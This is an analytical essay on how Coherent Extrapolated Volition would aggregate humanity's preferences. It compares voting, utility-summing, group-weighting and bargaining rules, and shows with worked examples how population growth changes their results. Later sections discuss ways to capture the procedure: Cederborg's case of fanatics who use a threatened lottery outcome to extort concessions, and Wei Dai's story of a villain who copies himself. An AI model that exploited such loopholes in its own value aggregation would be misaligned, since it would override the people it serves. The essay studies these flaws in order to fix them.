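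The two orders can give opposite results. Suppose 60 people support plan Y at a level of 0.4 out of 1, and 40 people support it at 0.9. Suppose also that reflection makes opinions more definite, moving any level below 0.5 to 0 and any level above 0.5 to 1.

| Order | First step | Second step | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealise, then combine | 60 people move to 0 and 40 to 1 | The average is 0.40 | X |
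| Combine, then idealise | The average is 0.60 | The average moves to 1 | Y |

The people and the rules are the same across the rows. The order also changes how much group size matters. If the designer idealises first, X wins once the less enthusiastic group exceeds half of the population, but if the designer combines first, that group must exceed four-fifths. The two orders would always give the same result if reflection changed everyone's opinion by the same proportion, but there is little reason to expect that.

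One reply to the post is that grand ideological visions would lose much of their influence under proper extrapolation, which would consider how people would react to living in particular situations. On this view, the Marxist and the libertarian might both reject the worlds they had designed. Another commenter expects people to compromise more as they reflect, citing a historical trend towards cooperation. Someone else points out that social pressure makes people behave alike much faster than it makes them value the same things, so the agreement hoped for in the post may be shallow.

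Combining preferences before extrapolating them is also difficult because extrapolation corrects a person's false beliefs, and an average of many people's preferences has no beliefs to correct. A designer would need to invent a collective mind with opinions about how to reflect, and people who disagreed about how to reflect would disagree about what that mind should be like. Starting from unreflective preferences also builds in whatever mistakes are common on the date the preferences are read.

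Yudkowsky was prepared to let an AI try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no coherent answer, but he did not specify either order. He limited the search to avoid gerrymandering. But if both orders in the table counted as acceptable, the choice between X and Y would depend on which one the AI tried first.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

Researchers can't observe fully idealised preferences, but they can compare people's answers before and after a few days of learning and discussion. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants then spend a weekend in small groups with neutral moderators, question panels of competing experts, and answer the original questions again.

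*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) analysed nine such polls, in which between 132 and 343 people ranked options on 13 issues in total. Six polls concerned electricity supply in Texas. The others covered the British monarchy, Australia's proposed republic, and local questions in New Haven, Connecticut.

The researchers wanted to know whether discussion gives people's preferences a common structure. Without one, majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of voters rank three options X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. This cannot happen if preferences are single-peaked, that is, if the options can be placed on a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. Coal, gas and wind power might be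 ordered this way, from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. Someone who liked wind best would then put gas second and coal last.

List and colleagues measured the largest proportion of participants whose rankings fitted a single line, which rose by about 10 percentage points on average. The clearest case was a proposal for towns around New Haven to share tax revenue, where the proportion rose from 52% to 80%. It barely changed on average for the three issues that had already received a lot of public attention. It rose by about 15 points among participants who knew more by the end and about 5 points among the rest, so participants were probably not just copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

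Participants came to agree more about what they were disagreeing about, but they did not generally agree more about which option was best. The chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same favourite rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell by nearly 5 percentage points on average.

On eight of the 13 issues, discussion also changed which option could beat every other in a majority vote. In Australia, the number of participants choosing each option as their favourite changed greatly.

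| Favourite option for Australia's head of state | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| President elected by the people | 170 | 67 |
| President appointed by parliament | 69 | 209 |
| The Queen | 91 | 51 |

A poll before the event would have favoured an elected president, and a poll at the end would have favoured an appointed one. Such large changes after so little reflection support the case against simply acting on what people currently say. They also show that the result of a single round of reflection can depend heavily on what information people receive and when they give their views.

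Numbers still matter when preferences share a common structure. When preferences are single-peaked, the median voter's favourite wins. Suppose 35 people prefer coal, 25 gas and 40 wind, and everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the line from coal to gas to wind. The median voter prefers gas. If 30 more supporters of wind join, the median voter prefers wind, although everyone still understands the choice in the same way.

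A weekend of discussion is closest to what Yudkowsky called a short-distance extrapolation. The participants learned some facts and heard some arguments, but they did not become wiser or better people in two days, and the organisers chose the briefing materials. Their continued disagreement doesn't show that they would still disagree after centuries of reflection. More sessions would not necessarily settle the question, because it can be hard to tell progress from mere change, as the results in *Moral Change or Noise?* illustrate.

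Agreement after discussion would be ambiguous, because people who simply averaged their opinions would also agree. A more informative experiment would give the same briefing materials to groups with different starting mixes, such as 60 supporters of X and 40 of Y in one group and the reverse in another. If the groups were still 20 points apart after discussion, the starting numbers would have carried through to the result. If the gap closed, that would be some evidence of a common endpoint, although the briefing materials might have led both groups to it.

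## Combining the preferences: how each rule responds to group size

When people still disagree after reflection, the designer needs an aggregation rule to turn their idealised preferences into one result. Reasonable rules can lead to different plans from the same preferences. They also respond differently when one group grows, so how much a change in population matters depends on the rule.

Suppose 100 people have finished reflecting and still disagree about three plans. They fall into three groups whose members think alike. Each person rates their favourite plan 1, their least favourite 0, and the remaining plan according to how close it comes to the favourite. Economists call such ratings utilities.

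| Plan | Group A (45 people) | Group B (35 people) | Group C (20 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Y is a compromise that nobody ranks last. The Arbital account of CEV recommends a similar compromise for a helper who can bring only one kind of juice to two people. The helper should bring a kind they both like or, if there is none, look for a kind that one likes and the other doesn't mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. Y looks like the right choice by that standard, but several common rules reject it.

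### Counting votes

Under plurality rule, the plan with the most first choices wins. X has 45, Z has 35 and Y has 20, so X wins, although 55 of the 100 people rank it last. If one group makes up more than half the population, plurality gives it complete control. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) calls this a dictatorship by majority.

An instant run-off eliminates the plan with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Here that plan is Y, so C's 20 votes move to Z, and Z beats X by 55 to 45.

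Pairwise majority compares the plans two at a time. Y beats X by 55 to 45 because B and C prefer it, and beats Z by 65 to 35 because A and C prefer it, so Y wins. The three voting methods give three different winners from the same preferences.

Pairwise majority is the most attractive of the three in this case, but it produces no winner when majority preferences form a cycle. Newberry and Ord consider such cycles a major theoretical defect, because a series of separate votes could then leave everyone worse off than a different series would have. Putting every question into a single vote avoids the problem, but makes the decision too complicated for people to work through in practice. A superintelligence might manage it, though people would find the result harder to check.

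A designer could also protect an existing plan by requiring more than a simple majority to replace it. If Y were in force and Z needed two-thirds of the votes, B would fall far short with 35. A theorem named after the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor, which Katharina Berndt Rasmussen discusses in Bowman's collection, counts against such requirements. It shows that someone who is equally likely to be on either side of each future vote will get their way most often under simple majority. But the argument treats every victory as equally valuable, and some losses would be much worse than others.

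### Adding up strength of preference

A vote records which plan someone prefers but not by how much. Adding up everyone's utilities includes both. For plan Y the sum is:

45 × 0.6 + 35 × 0.5 + 20 × 1 = 64.5

X scores 45 and Z scores 43, so Y wins comfortably. Y would still win, with 73.5 to X's 60, if A grew to 60 people and became a majority, because A's members like Y nearly as much as X and the other groups strongly dislike X.

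The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for this method in 1955. Suppose each person has consistent preferences among gambles, so that a utility function can represent them. Suppose the group's preferences are consistent in the same way, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

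W(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ × uᵢ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is person i's utility from plan x, and aᵢ is that person's weight. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an online discussion, a commenter suggests that this theorem is more relevant to CEV than Kenneth Arrow's better-known impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that a rule using only people's rankings of three or more options cannot always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and judge each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, unless it follows one person. CEV would have information about how strongly people felt as well as how they ranked the options, so Arrow's theorem need not apply to it.

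Harsanyi's result doesn't determine what the weights should be. It also takes the group's membership as given, so it doesn't settle whether 45 more people in B should change the outcome. And some philosophers and economists reject its conditions. If Alice and Bob have equal claims to one dose of medicine, the expected sum of utilities is the same whether the dose goes to Alice outright or is assigned by a coin toss. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer.

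The more practical difficulty is comparing one person's utilities with another's. A rating of 1 means only that a plan is someone's favourite. A's members might be choosing a colour for the town hall, while B's members would lose their homes under X. If everything mattered 2.3 times as much to B as to A and C, Z would win by 88.5 to 87.25. This weighting has the same effect as adding about 45 people to B. Under summed utilities, then, an error in measuring strength of feeling can affect the result as much as a large change in population.

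Designers can avoid the comparison by normalising, which means rescaling everyone's ratings to a standard scale, in this example from 0 to 1. Newberry and Ord describe the aim as giving each view an equal say, and report that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour equalising the variance of the ratings (their spread around the average) instead of their range. The two methods almost agree in this example. But normalising treats the colour of the town hall and the loss of a home as equally important, so it hides the difference in importance that made adding utilities attractive.

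It can also let an option that nobody wants change the result. Suppose B has grown to 100 members, so Z beats Y by 108 to 97. Then somebody proposes plan Q, which A and C rate at 0. B dislikes Q so much that X falls halfway between Q and Z on its members' scale. Stretching B's ratings to run from 0 for Q to 1 for Z raises its rating of X to 0.5 and of Y to 0.75. Y now beats Z by 122 to 108, although nobody has changed their mind about X, Y or Z. Some problems of this kind are hard to avoid. The 2013 discussion also mentions that Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved an impossibility result like Arrow's for rules that use each person's strength of preference without a scale common to everyone.

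Voters who rate options on a scale in an ordinary election have a reason to exaggerate. CEV avoids this problem if the extrapolation works, because the AI infers what people would want instead of relying on them to report it honestly.

### What happens when only one group grows

Suppose B grows to b people, whether through births, arrivals or copying, while A stays at 45 and C at 20. The table gives the value of b at which each rule starts to choose Z.

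| Rule | Z's score | Score Z must beat | Z wins when B has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | b | 45 (for X) | More than 45 people |
| Pairwise majority | b | 65 (for Y against Z) | More than 65 people |
| Summed utilities | b + 8 | 47 + 0.5b (for Y) | More than 78 people |
| Two-thirds needed to replace Y | b | Must reach ⅔ × (65 + b) | At least 130 people |
| Equal weight for each group | 1.4 | 2.1 (for Y) | Never |

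Adding eleven people to B switches the plurality result from X to Z, without the compromise, Y, ever winning. Pairwise majority switches to Z once B outnumbers everyone else. The result under summed utilities switches slightly later, because each member of B prefers Z to Y by only 0.5, whereas each member of A and C prefers Y to Z by 0.6. That switching point therefore depends on how strongly people favour or oppose the compromise, as well as on group size.

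If all three groups doubled, to 90, 70 and 40 people, every count and sum in the original example would also double, and each rule would choose the same plan. All of these rules are therefore replication invariant, like simple majority rule. The result depends on the ratio between the groups, so growth can change it only if the groups grow at different rates.

No rule that treats people equally and respects unanimity can make unequal growth just as harmless. Under such a rule, a population made up entirely of A's members would have to get X, and one made up entirely of B's would have to get Z. If members of B replaced members of A one at a time, the result would have to change at some point. The designer can choose when the change happens, or use a lottery to spread it out, but can't remove it without giving some people more weight than others.

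### Adding people who should make no difference

Some rules respond to newcomers in ways that are hard to defend even if group size should matter. Suppose 33 people join the original 100. Eleven rank the plans X, Y, Z, eleven rank them Y, Z, X, and eleven rank them Z, X, Y. Each plan is first, second and third equally often, so the newcomers as a whole give no reason to prefer one plan over another.

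If the 33 newcomers rate their second choice 0.5, they add 16.5 to each plan's summed utility, and Y still wins. Under pairwise majority, however, Y no longer wins. X now beats Y 67 to 66, Y beats Z 87 to 46, and Z beats X 77 to 56.

Social choice theorists call the property that fails here reinforcement. If two populations would choose the same plan, their combined population should choose it too. If one population's tie includes the other's winner, the combined population should choose that winner. The mathematician H. Peyton Young showed in the 1970s that, under some mild conditions, the only rules based on rankings that satisfy reinforcement are those that award a fixed number of points for each place. Plurality is one of them, with one point for first place and none for the others. No rule that always chooses the plan that wins every pairwise comparison, when there is one, can satisfy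 reinforcement.

Reinforcement matters if a designer plans to extrapolate preferences country by country and then merge the results. Without it, the rule could select Y for each of two countries but something else for the two combined.

A related property, participation, requires that adding a person to the base never leads to a result that the person likes less. An instant run-off violates it in the example. With all 45 members of A in the base, the winner is Z, A's least favourite plan. If the designer overlooked 26 of them, A's first choice would have only 19 votes and would be eliminated before C's. Those 19 votes would then move to Y, which all 26 prefer to Z, and Y would beat Z by 39 to 35.

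The economist Hervé Moulin called this kind of failure the no-show paradox, because in an election the 26 would do better to stay at home. In 1988 he proved that, with at least four options and enough voters, the paradox can occur under every rule that always picks the option that beats each of the others one-on-one, when there is one. Plurality and summed utilities avoid the paradox, because an extra person always adds at least as much support to a plan they prefer as to one they like less.

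In CEV, the no-show paradox would be more an injustice than a temptation to abstain, because nobody can opt out of being counted. Members of an uncontacted tribe would not know that counting them had hurt them. A group could also get a worse outcome because it had grown, which would be at odds with honouring its members' wishes.

None of the rules so far has every advantage. Pairwise majority doesn't require comparing people's utilities, but newcomers can overturn its result. Summing utilities satisfies reinforcement and participation, but only if the designer can find a common scale and keep it fixed when the options change.

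### Giving each group an equal say

The only way to make B's growth irrelevant in the table was to weight groups equally. The designer averages the ratings within each group and adds the three averages. Y scores 0.6 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.1, Z scores 1.4 and X scores 1, whatever the size of each group. (If each group simply cast one vote for its favourite, the result would be a three-way tie.)

This protects small groups, but it makes people count very unequally. If B grew to 4,500 members while C stayed at 20, one member of C would have as much weight as 225 members of B. A single eccentric whom the designer recognised as a group would have as much weight as all 4,500 members of B together.

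The result would also depend on who defines the groups. If B's members persuaded the designer that they were three groups, perhaps because they favoured Z for three different reasons, Z would win by 3.4 to 3.1, even though B had gained no members. Newberry and Ord describe the reverse problem in moral philosophy. Someone who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true, and 10% sure of egoism, might follow whichever theory they find most likely. If utilitarianism comes in ten equally plausible versions, each has a probability of only 9%, so this person would follow egoism. Under plurality, a widely held view can lose in the same way if its supporters are split among several similar versions.

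No way of dividing people into groups is neutral. If the designer groups people by what they want, every new opinion creates a new group. Nationality or religion would give more stable groups, but their members disagree with one another, and history has shaped the groups' boundaries. Federations face the same problem when they count states as well as citizens. This is another form of the boundary problem, because someone has to decide which groups exist before any group can have an equal say.

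An unexpected drawback of mixing the two approaches is that the result can change even when every group grows by the same proportion. Suppose each group receives 20 units of weight plus one for each member, and B has 100 members. The groups' weights are then 65, 120 and 40, and Y beats Z by 139 to 136. If every group doubled in size, the weights would become 110, 220 and 60, and Z would win by 244 to 236. The mixed rule is not replication invariant, because the fixed allowance matters less as the population grows.

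### CEV's rules for agreement and opposition

The original version of CEV doesn't use any of these rules. Coherence increases as more people agree and decreases as more disagree, but Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that it is "not a simple question of a majority vote". Coherence also increases when people hold their wishes more firmly, through stronger emotions or more settled philosophy.

Opposition also counts for less if it is muddled. Yudkowsky calls a preference muddled if it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one but complain if they didn't. In his example, 10% of humanity with a strong, clear preference might be enough to cancel out 60% with a slight, muddled preference the other way.

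He gives no formula, but simply multiplying group size, strength and clarity shows how this could happen. If 60 people have a preference with a strength of 0.2 and a clarity of 0.5, and ten opponents have one with a strength of 0.9 and a clarity of 1, the larger group has a total of 6 and the smaller has 9. The larger group would still win if it grew beyond 90 people.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and to require more agreement for action as the future it was steering towards became narrower. He asked it to be conservative about saying "yes" and to "listen carefully for 'no'". Uncertainty should weaken the case for bringing something about much more than the case for preventing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand.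 He thinks that may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

We can apply this to the three groups by treating a rating of 0.5 as indifference between a plan and leaving things alone. Ratings above 0.5 are support, and ratings below it are opposition, which counts double.

| Plan | Support | Opposition | Support minus twice the opposition |
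|---|---|---|---|
| X | 22.5 | 27.5 | −32.5 |
| Y | 14.5 | 0 | 14.5 |
| Z | 17.5 | 24.5 | −31.5 |

The AI would act on Y, which has the least support of the three but no opposition. Z would overtake Y only if B grew beyond 127 people, compared with 78 if support and opposition counted equally. If B's wishes were muddled and counted for half, B would have to grow beyond 254. Rules of this kind make the result much less sensitive to growth, but they also lead the AI to leave things alone more often. If Y were not available, the AI would do nothing, even though 45 people badly wanted X and 35 badly wanted Z.

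A bias towards "no" favours people who are content with how things are. A group that wanted to end some widespread cruelty would have to overcome the objections of those who benefited from it, unless the AI described the change as preventing harm instead of doing good. The description would affect how much support the change needed, so the designer would have to specify how the AI should choose it.

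Yudkowsky also leaves it unclear whether his rules are replication invariant, because he says that coherence increases as more people agree but not whether he means a number or a share. His example with 60% and 10% suggests a share. If absolute numbers mattered, a larger population with the same mix of opinions could more easily reach the level of agreement needed to act.

By the end of the same essay, he worried that these rules would create too much inertia. If every change required compromise, people might never agree enough to escape the programmers' first attempt. The compromise requirement would also be hard to abolish, because abolishing it would require compromise. He thought that a strong enough win should perhaps be enough to rewrite the whole procedure, and said he would rather live in a world that "required compromises when writing rules, but not meta-rules" (the rules for making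 rules). He now treated his earlier proposals as features that humanity might later want in its permanent arrangements. They could be part of the starting procedure only if they didn't obstruct its revision.

His worry is reasonable, since a procedure that can't correct its mistakes is dangerous. But the change weakens the protection for minorities when they most need it. If a large group could rewrite the rules outright, it could remove the extra weight given to strong opposition. As that group grew, it would then win more decisions and also come closer to controlling how the AI makes them.

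### Lotteries and bargains

A designer could pick one person at random and follow that person's idealised preference, rather than choose the plan with the most support. Theorists call this random dictatorship. In the example, X has a 45% chance, Z 35% and Y 20%. As B grows, Z's chance rises gradually, reaching 50% when B has 65 members and two-thirds when it has 130, so no single birth decides the outcome. But once the lottery is drawn, everyone would live under one person's choice.

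All three groups could do better by agreeing on Y before the draw. The lottery gives A's members an average rating of 0.57, B's 0.45 and C's 0.34, while Y would give them 0.6, 0.5 and 1. Bargaining theory studies such agreements, in which people compare a deal with what they would get if talks failed.

In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) built on this idea, which he had developed with Toby Ord, to design a decision procedure for one person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. They act as though a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Unknown to them, the option with the most votes always wins.

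The pretence removes what Bostrom calls the artificial 50% threshold, above which a majority could ignore everyone else. Delegates for a small minority have something to trade, because even a few votes for an option appear to give it some chance. In his example, someone gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism. The parliament mostly lets this person live selfishly, but they might donate some of their income to research on preventing human extinction, which is especially important under total utilitarianism. Bostrom offers the model as a metaphor that seems roughly right, not as a complete theory.

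Newberry and Ord later developed the proposal in more detail. The arithmetic of the draw is the same as in random dictatorship, but they distinguish the two because delegates may already have agreed to vote for a compromise. They also argue that adding up utilities tends to pick extreme options. The example supports this claim if we leave C out. Summed utilities then choose Y only when B has between 37 and 53 members, whereas Y would win whenever B had between 16 and 104 if A and B could trade votes.

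The Arbital account adapts the parliament to CEV, with delegates representing people instead of theories. When B has 35 members, all 100 delegates gain by voting for Y. Once B grows beyond 45, its delegates expect more from the lottery than from Y, so they no longer accept Y outright. But A's delegates can still offer to switch their 45 votes from X to Y if some of B's delegates switch from Z to Y.

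For each vote A moves, A loses 0.4 and B gains 0.5. For each vote B moves, B loses 0.5 and A gains 0.6. A loses 45 × 0.4 = 18 by moving its 45 votes, so it needs B to move at least 30 in return, since 30 × 0.6 = 18. B gains 45 × 0.5 = 22.5 from A's votes, so it will move at most 45 of its own. Together with C's 20 votes, these give Y between 95 and 110. Z wins only when B has more than 125 members if A bargains badly, or more than 155 if A bargains well.

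The parliament therefore keeps the compromise over a wider range of group sizes than pairwise majority or summed utilities do. It also avoids comparing different people's utilities, because each side weighs only its own gains against its own losses. If all of B's ratings were ten times as large, B would still give up at most 45 votes.

The model leaves open a range from 125 to 155. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) use bargaining theory to examine this range. The standard solution, due to the mathematician John Nash, is the agreement that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal. A designer who adopted it would have a single answer, but would still have to say what happens if talks fail.

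The delegates must believe in a lottery that never takes place, which creates a further difficulty for CEV. Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates don't know the lottery won't happen, and this is harmless when the delegates represent moral theories. But Arbital describes CEV as what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, and the AI knows there is no lottery. The designer would have to separate the fully informed people from the deceived delegates who represent them.

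### When a few people want to harm the rest

A much more serious flaw is that the imaginary lottery can give enormous power to a tiny group whose members want other people to suffer, as Thomas Cederborg showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023).

In his thought experiment, a few fanatics consider everyone else a heretic and sincerely want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. Their delegates prefer a large chance of a lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum. Everyone else's delegates do too, because the maximum punishment is so terrible that even a small chance of it is worse than the lesser one. All delegates must act as though each vote for the maximum punishment might succeed. The fanatics will give up those votes only if most heretics vote for the lesser punishment, so most heretics do.

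The lesser punishment can be arbitrarily horrific as long as the AI can think of something far worse, which a superintelligence could easily do. The heretics vote for their own punishment to avoid the worse one, even though the fanatics have too few votes to win a plurality for it.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital account in 2023. He puts the problem in numbers. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. A lottery between the two would then be worth:

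0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

An empty future is worth 0, which is slightly better than the lottery. The other 99% would therefore give up the whole future to avoid the lottery, and the 1% could take it. If hell were 1,000 times as bad, about one person in 1,000 could do the same.

In the example, a single newcomer could have this effect. Suppose the newcomer wants plan R, which the original 100 people rate at −100. Plan R would get one first choice under plurality, and its summed utility would be −9,999, so it could not win under either rule. In the parliament, it appears to have one chance in 101. Even if everybody else had agreed on Y, A's members would expect an average of about −0.4, which is worse than the 0 they would get from Z. They would therefore accept a plan they liked less than Z to make the newcomer drop R. The AI's choice would then depend more on who threatened the worst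 outcome than on how many people wanted each plan.

Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use random dictatorship as the starting point for negotiations. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to implement CEV. Cederborg dates the Arbital proposal to 2016, so the flaw had been there for about seven years.

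If the AI did nothing when talks failed, the fanatics could no longer threaten hell as the alternative to a deal. But people who already have wealth and power could then refuse any deal that reduced either, which would bring back weighting by influence. Replacing the lottery with a vote count isn't safe either because, as Cederborg points out, any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

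Cederborg's own fix is to limit which preferences count. The AI would consider a preference about a particular person only if it expressed concern for that person's wellbeing or if that person would approve of its being considered. The fanatics' wish to hurt heretics would then be excluded before bargaining began, so they could not use it as a threat. Cederborg also argues that no AI should simply do what a group wants, because each person in a group of billions has almost no influence over the group's wishes about them.

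The repair resolves the problem in the thought experiment and protects people however many others want to hurt them, but it would be harder to apply to ordinary cases. A wish to imprison a murderer is about the murderer, who may not approve. A fanatic might sincerely believe that punishment is good for the heretic's soul, so the AI would need an account of wellbeing that the fanatic rejects. Many preferences also affect people without being about anyone in particular, such as a wish for cheap power from a dam that would flood somebody's valley.

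Yudkowsky resisted a similar demand in 2004, when a questioner, Christian Rovner, wanted individuals to have power over themselves that no majority could override. Yudkowsky replied that building this in would choose libertarianism on humanity's behalf, and he wasn't sure libertarianism was right. He worried about babies, whose extrapolated wishes might not include growing into ordinary adults, and asked whether people were sure they didn't want "a tyranny of the 95% majority". Cederborg's version handles the case of babies better than a pure right of self-rule, since parents' hopes for a baby usually express concern for its wellbeing.

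The Arbital account contains another safeguard that might stop the fanatics. If the project's contributors rejected the first result, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. Yudkowsky thinks those excluded would have little ground for complaint, because they would have done the same to others. But the contributors would first have to recognise that the apparent agreement behind the first result came from a threat, and vote it down.

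## When births, deaths and migration change the result

If a rule gives people equal weight and respects unanimity, the growth of one group can eventually change the result. How soon this happens depends on how fast the group grows and whether its children keep its views.

### How fast shares move

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a population and grows by 2% a year, while the number of other people stays constant. If the population starts at 100, the group reaches half of the total after t years, where:

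10 × 1.02ᵗ = 90

This gives t = ln 9 ÷ ln 1.02, or about 111 years. At 1% a year it would take 221 years, and at 3% only 74. The Amish of North America have grown even faster, at roughly 3.5% a year, from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 today, though they are still only about one person in a thousand there.

The calculation assumes that every child keeps the group's views. Suppose instead that births add 3% to the group each year and deaths remove 1%, but some of the children join the rest of the population, where families only replace themselves.

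| Children who keep the group's views | Group's share after 100 years | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 111 years |
| 90% | 36% | 141 years |
| 80% | 28% | 195 years |
| 60% | 17% | Never |

If 60% of the group's children stay in it, the rest of the population gains three people for every two the group gains, so the group's share never passes 40%. If only a third stay, they just replace the members who die, and the group's share falls. Birth rates alone are therefore a poor predictor of which views will spread.

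Members of a group also disagree with one another. Suppose 70% of the growing group and 45% of everyone else favour plan Y. Support for Y starts at 47.5% and passes 50% when the group reaches 20% of the population. If every generation keeps these opinions, that takes about 41 years, long before the group is a majority. If the group is split on a question in the same proportions as everyone else, its growth doesn't change the result.

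This point came up in the online discussion of Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), a short story about a villain who tries to capture CEV by copying himself. A commenter called Roko compared the story with a 2008 United States Census Bureau projection that racial minorities would together outnumber white Americans by 2042. NancyLebovitz replied that black, Hispanic, East Asian and South Asian Americans would not form a single power bloc. Roko admitted having no idea what effect the change would have. The same projection had minorities outnumbering white Americans among under-18s by 2023. A growing group is usually younger than average, so it makes up a larger share of a base that includes children, as CEV's does, than of an adult electorate.

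Migration can change shares much faster than births can, but only if the base has a border. A person who moves from Lagos to London has the same weight in CEV before and after, because the base includes all living people. Moving might still affect the result indirectly, by changing the person's opinions or how many children they have. It would have a direct effect if the designer gave each country an equal say, or ran a separate procedure for each.

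### Which past date would be fair?

One response to uneven growth is to fix the base at an earlier date, but a commenter on Wei Dai's story pointed out that the population at any date reflects earlier gains and losses. A base fixed at the year 2000 favours the groups that grew most between 1900 and 2000, and one fixed at 1900 favours those that grew most before then. The commenter asked why the villain's increase was any less legitimate than those earlier ones.

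Estimates of world population, which are rough for the earlier dates, show how much the choice could matter.

| Year | Africa's share | Europe's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 13% | 21% |
| 1900 | 8% | 25% |
| 2000 | 13% | 12% |
| 2026 | 19% | 9% |

Of these dates, 1900 gives Europe its largest share and Africa its smallest. Africa's share had fallen since 1750 partly because of the slave trade and colonial conquest, so 1900 would be a poor choice for anyone who wants a population unaffected by injustice.

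It is also unclear what using the population of 1900 would mean. The designer could hardly extrapolate the preferences of people who are nearly all dead, but could weight living people to match each continent's share of the population in 1900. Each African would then have a weight of about 0.4 and each European about 2.8, so one European would count as much as six or seven Africans. The designer would also have to decide how to classify people with ancestors from both continents.

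The regress is a serious problem only if today's shares must have arisen fairly. Equal weights for living people rest on a different idea, that each person's preferences matter equally however that person came to exist. Someone who accepts this does not need a fair starting date. However, equal weights do not stop people from changing the population before the reading.

A commenter called Alexandros suggested setting the cut-off at the moment when someone first proposed CEV. This would end the regress, because nobody could have tried to influence a procedure that no one had thought of. But Yudkowsky published the proposal in 2004, and over a third of the people alive in 2026, almost three billion, were born later. The cut-off would exclude all of them to keep out a few manipulators, although hardly any of their parents had heard of CEV.

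### Ignoring changes made on purpose

Another proposal in the discussion was to look at why the numbers had changed. Gunnar_Zarncke argued that the villain's copies differed from ordinary population growth because he made them intentionally, and society often treats deliberate acts differently. The rule at first excluded all intentional changes in numbers, whether through cloning, birth control or murder. A commenter, Jiro, objected that nobody was seriously proposing to add a couple of million Carthaginians to the count because Rome had wiped out Carthage. Gunnar_Zarncke then limited the rule to changes that people made to gain a larger share of CEV's benefits, which the Romans could not have had in mind.

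The narrower rule leaves out many deliberate changes. In 1966, for instance, Romania's government banned most abortions because it wanted a larger population, and births nearly doubled the following year. The rule would not cover this ban because the government was not trying to influence CEV, even though the ban changed Romania's share of humanity as much as it would have if that had been the aim.

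Motives are also hard to determine, especially when people have several. A government might pay for larger families because it needs future taxpayers, wants more supporters, or both. Alexandros wondered how to separate deliberate extermination from natural evolution and called the question "a rabbit-hole I can't see the way out of". An AI that could extrapolate billions of people's preferences might also identify their motives, but someone would still have to decide how much bad intent was enough to matter.

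Even when manipulation is clear, the designer must decide how to count the people it produced. If a movement persuades its members to have 10,000 extra children before preferences are read, excluding those children would punish them for their parents' plan. Reducing the organisers' weight would be fairer, but a few organisers have too little weight for this to offset 10,000 people.

Gunnar_Zarncke compared the situation to a rich ancestor's will. An heir who kills another heir after the ancestor's death usually forfeits their share, but one who does so earlier keeps it unless the will provides otherwise. Children born later may divide their parent's share or receive full shares of their own, depending on the terms. Similarly, a designer could announce that any child born from now on will share their parents' weight. A couple with six later children would then divide a weight of 2 among eight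 people, or 0.25 each, while a couple with one later child would have 0.67 per person.

This rule would remove the incentive to have children for the sake of influence, without anyone having to examine the parents' motives. But it would also make a person's weight depend on how many siblings they had. That drawback seems to outweigh the benefit in a base of eight billion people, where one family's choice makes almost no difference. The rule is easier to defend when a few people can create an enormous number of new members with few resources, as Wei Dai's villain does.

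### Old wrongs and missing people

Rome's destruction of Carthage raises the question of how long a wrong should affect the count. Gunnar_Zarncke suggested that our ancestors' deeds become "time-barred" because societies forget them, even if individuals can be prosecuted for murder at any time. Zarncke's example was how little young people know about the Holocaust.

Forgetting a wrong does not undo its effect on population size. The world's Jewish population was about 16.6 million in 1939 and is still slightly smaller today, while the world's total population has more than tripled. If claims based on past wrongs lapsed as memories faded, a group that killed its opponents would also gain by suppressing the evidence.

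The philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a better reason for letting some claims lapse in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992). He argues that changes in circumstances can make an arrangement just even though it began with a wrong. If one group seizes another's waterhole and a drought then dries up every other source, justice may require the two groups to share it. Similarly, the descendants of settlers may have no other home, which gives them a claim of their own even if a government settled their ancestors there unjustly. On this view, the original inhabitants' claim may also survive in a different form, so the passage of time alone does not determine whether a claim lapses.

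A designer could instead try to count the people who would have lived if a mass killing had not happened. This can't work for Carthage, because different people would have been born if the city had survived. A count that included the Carthaginians' descendants would therefore also have to leave out many people who actually exist, which is an instance of the non-identity problem. Nobody could say what those descendants would have wanted, either.

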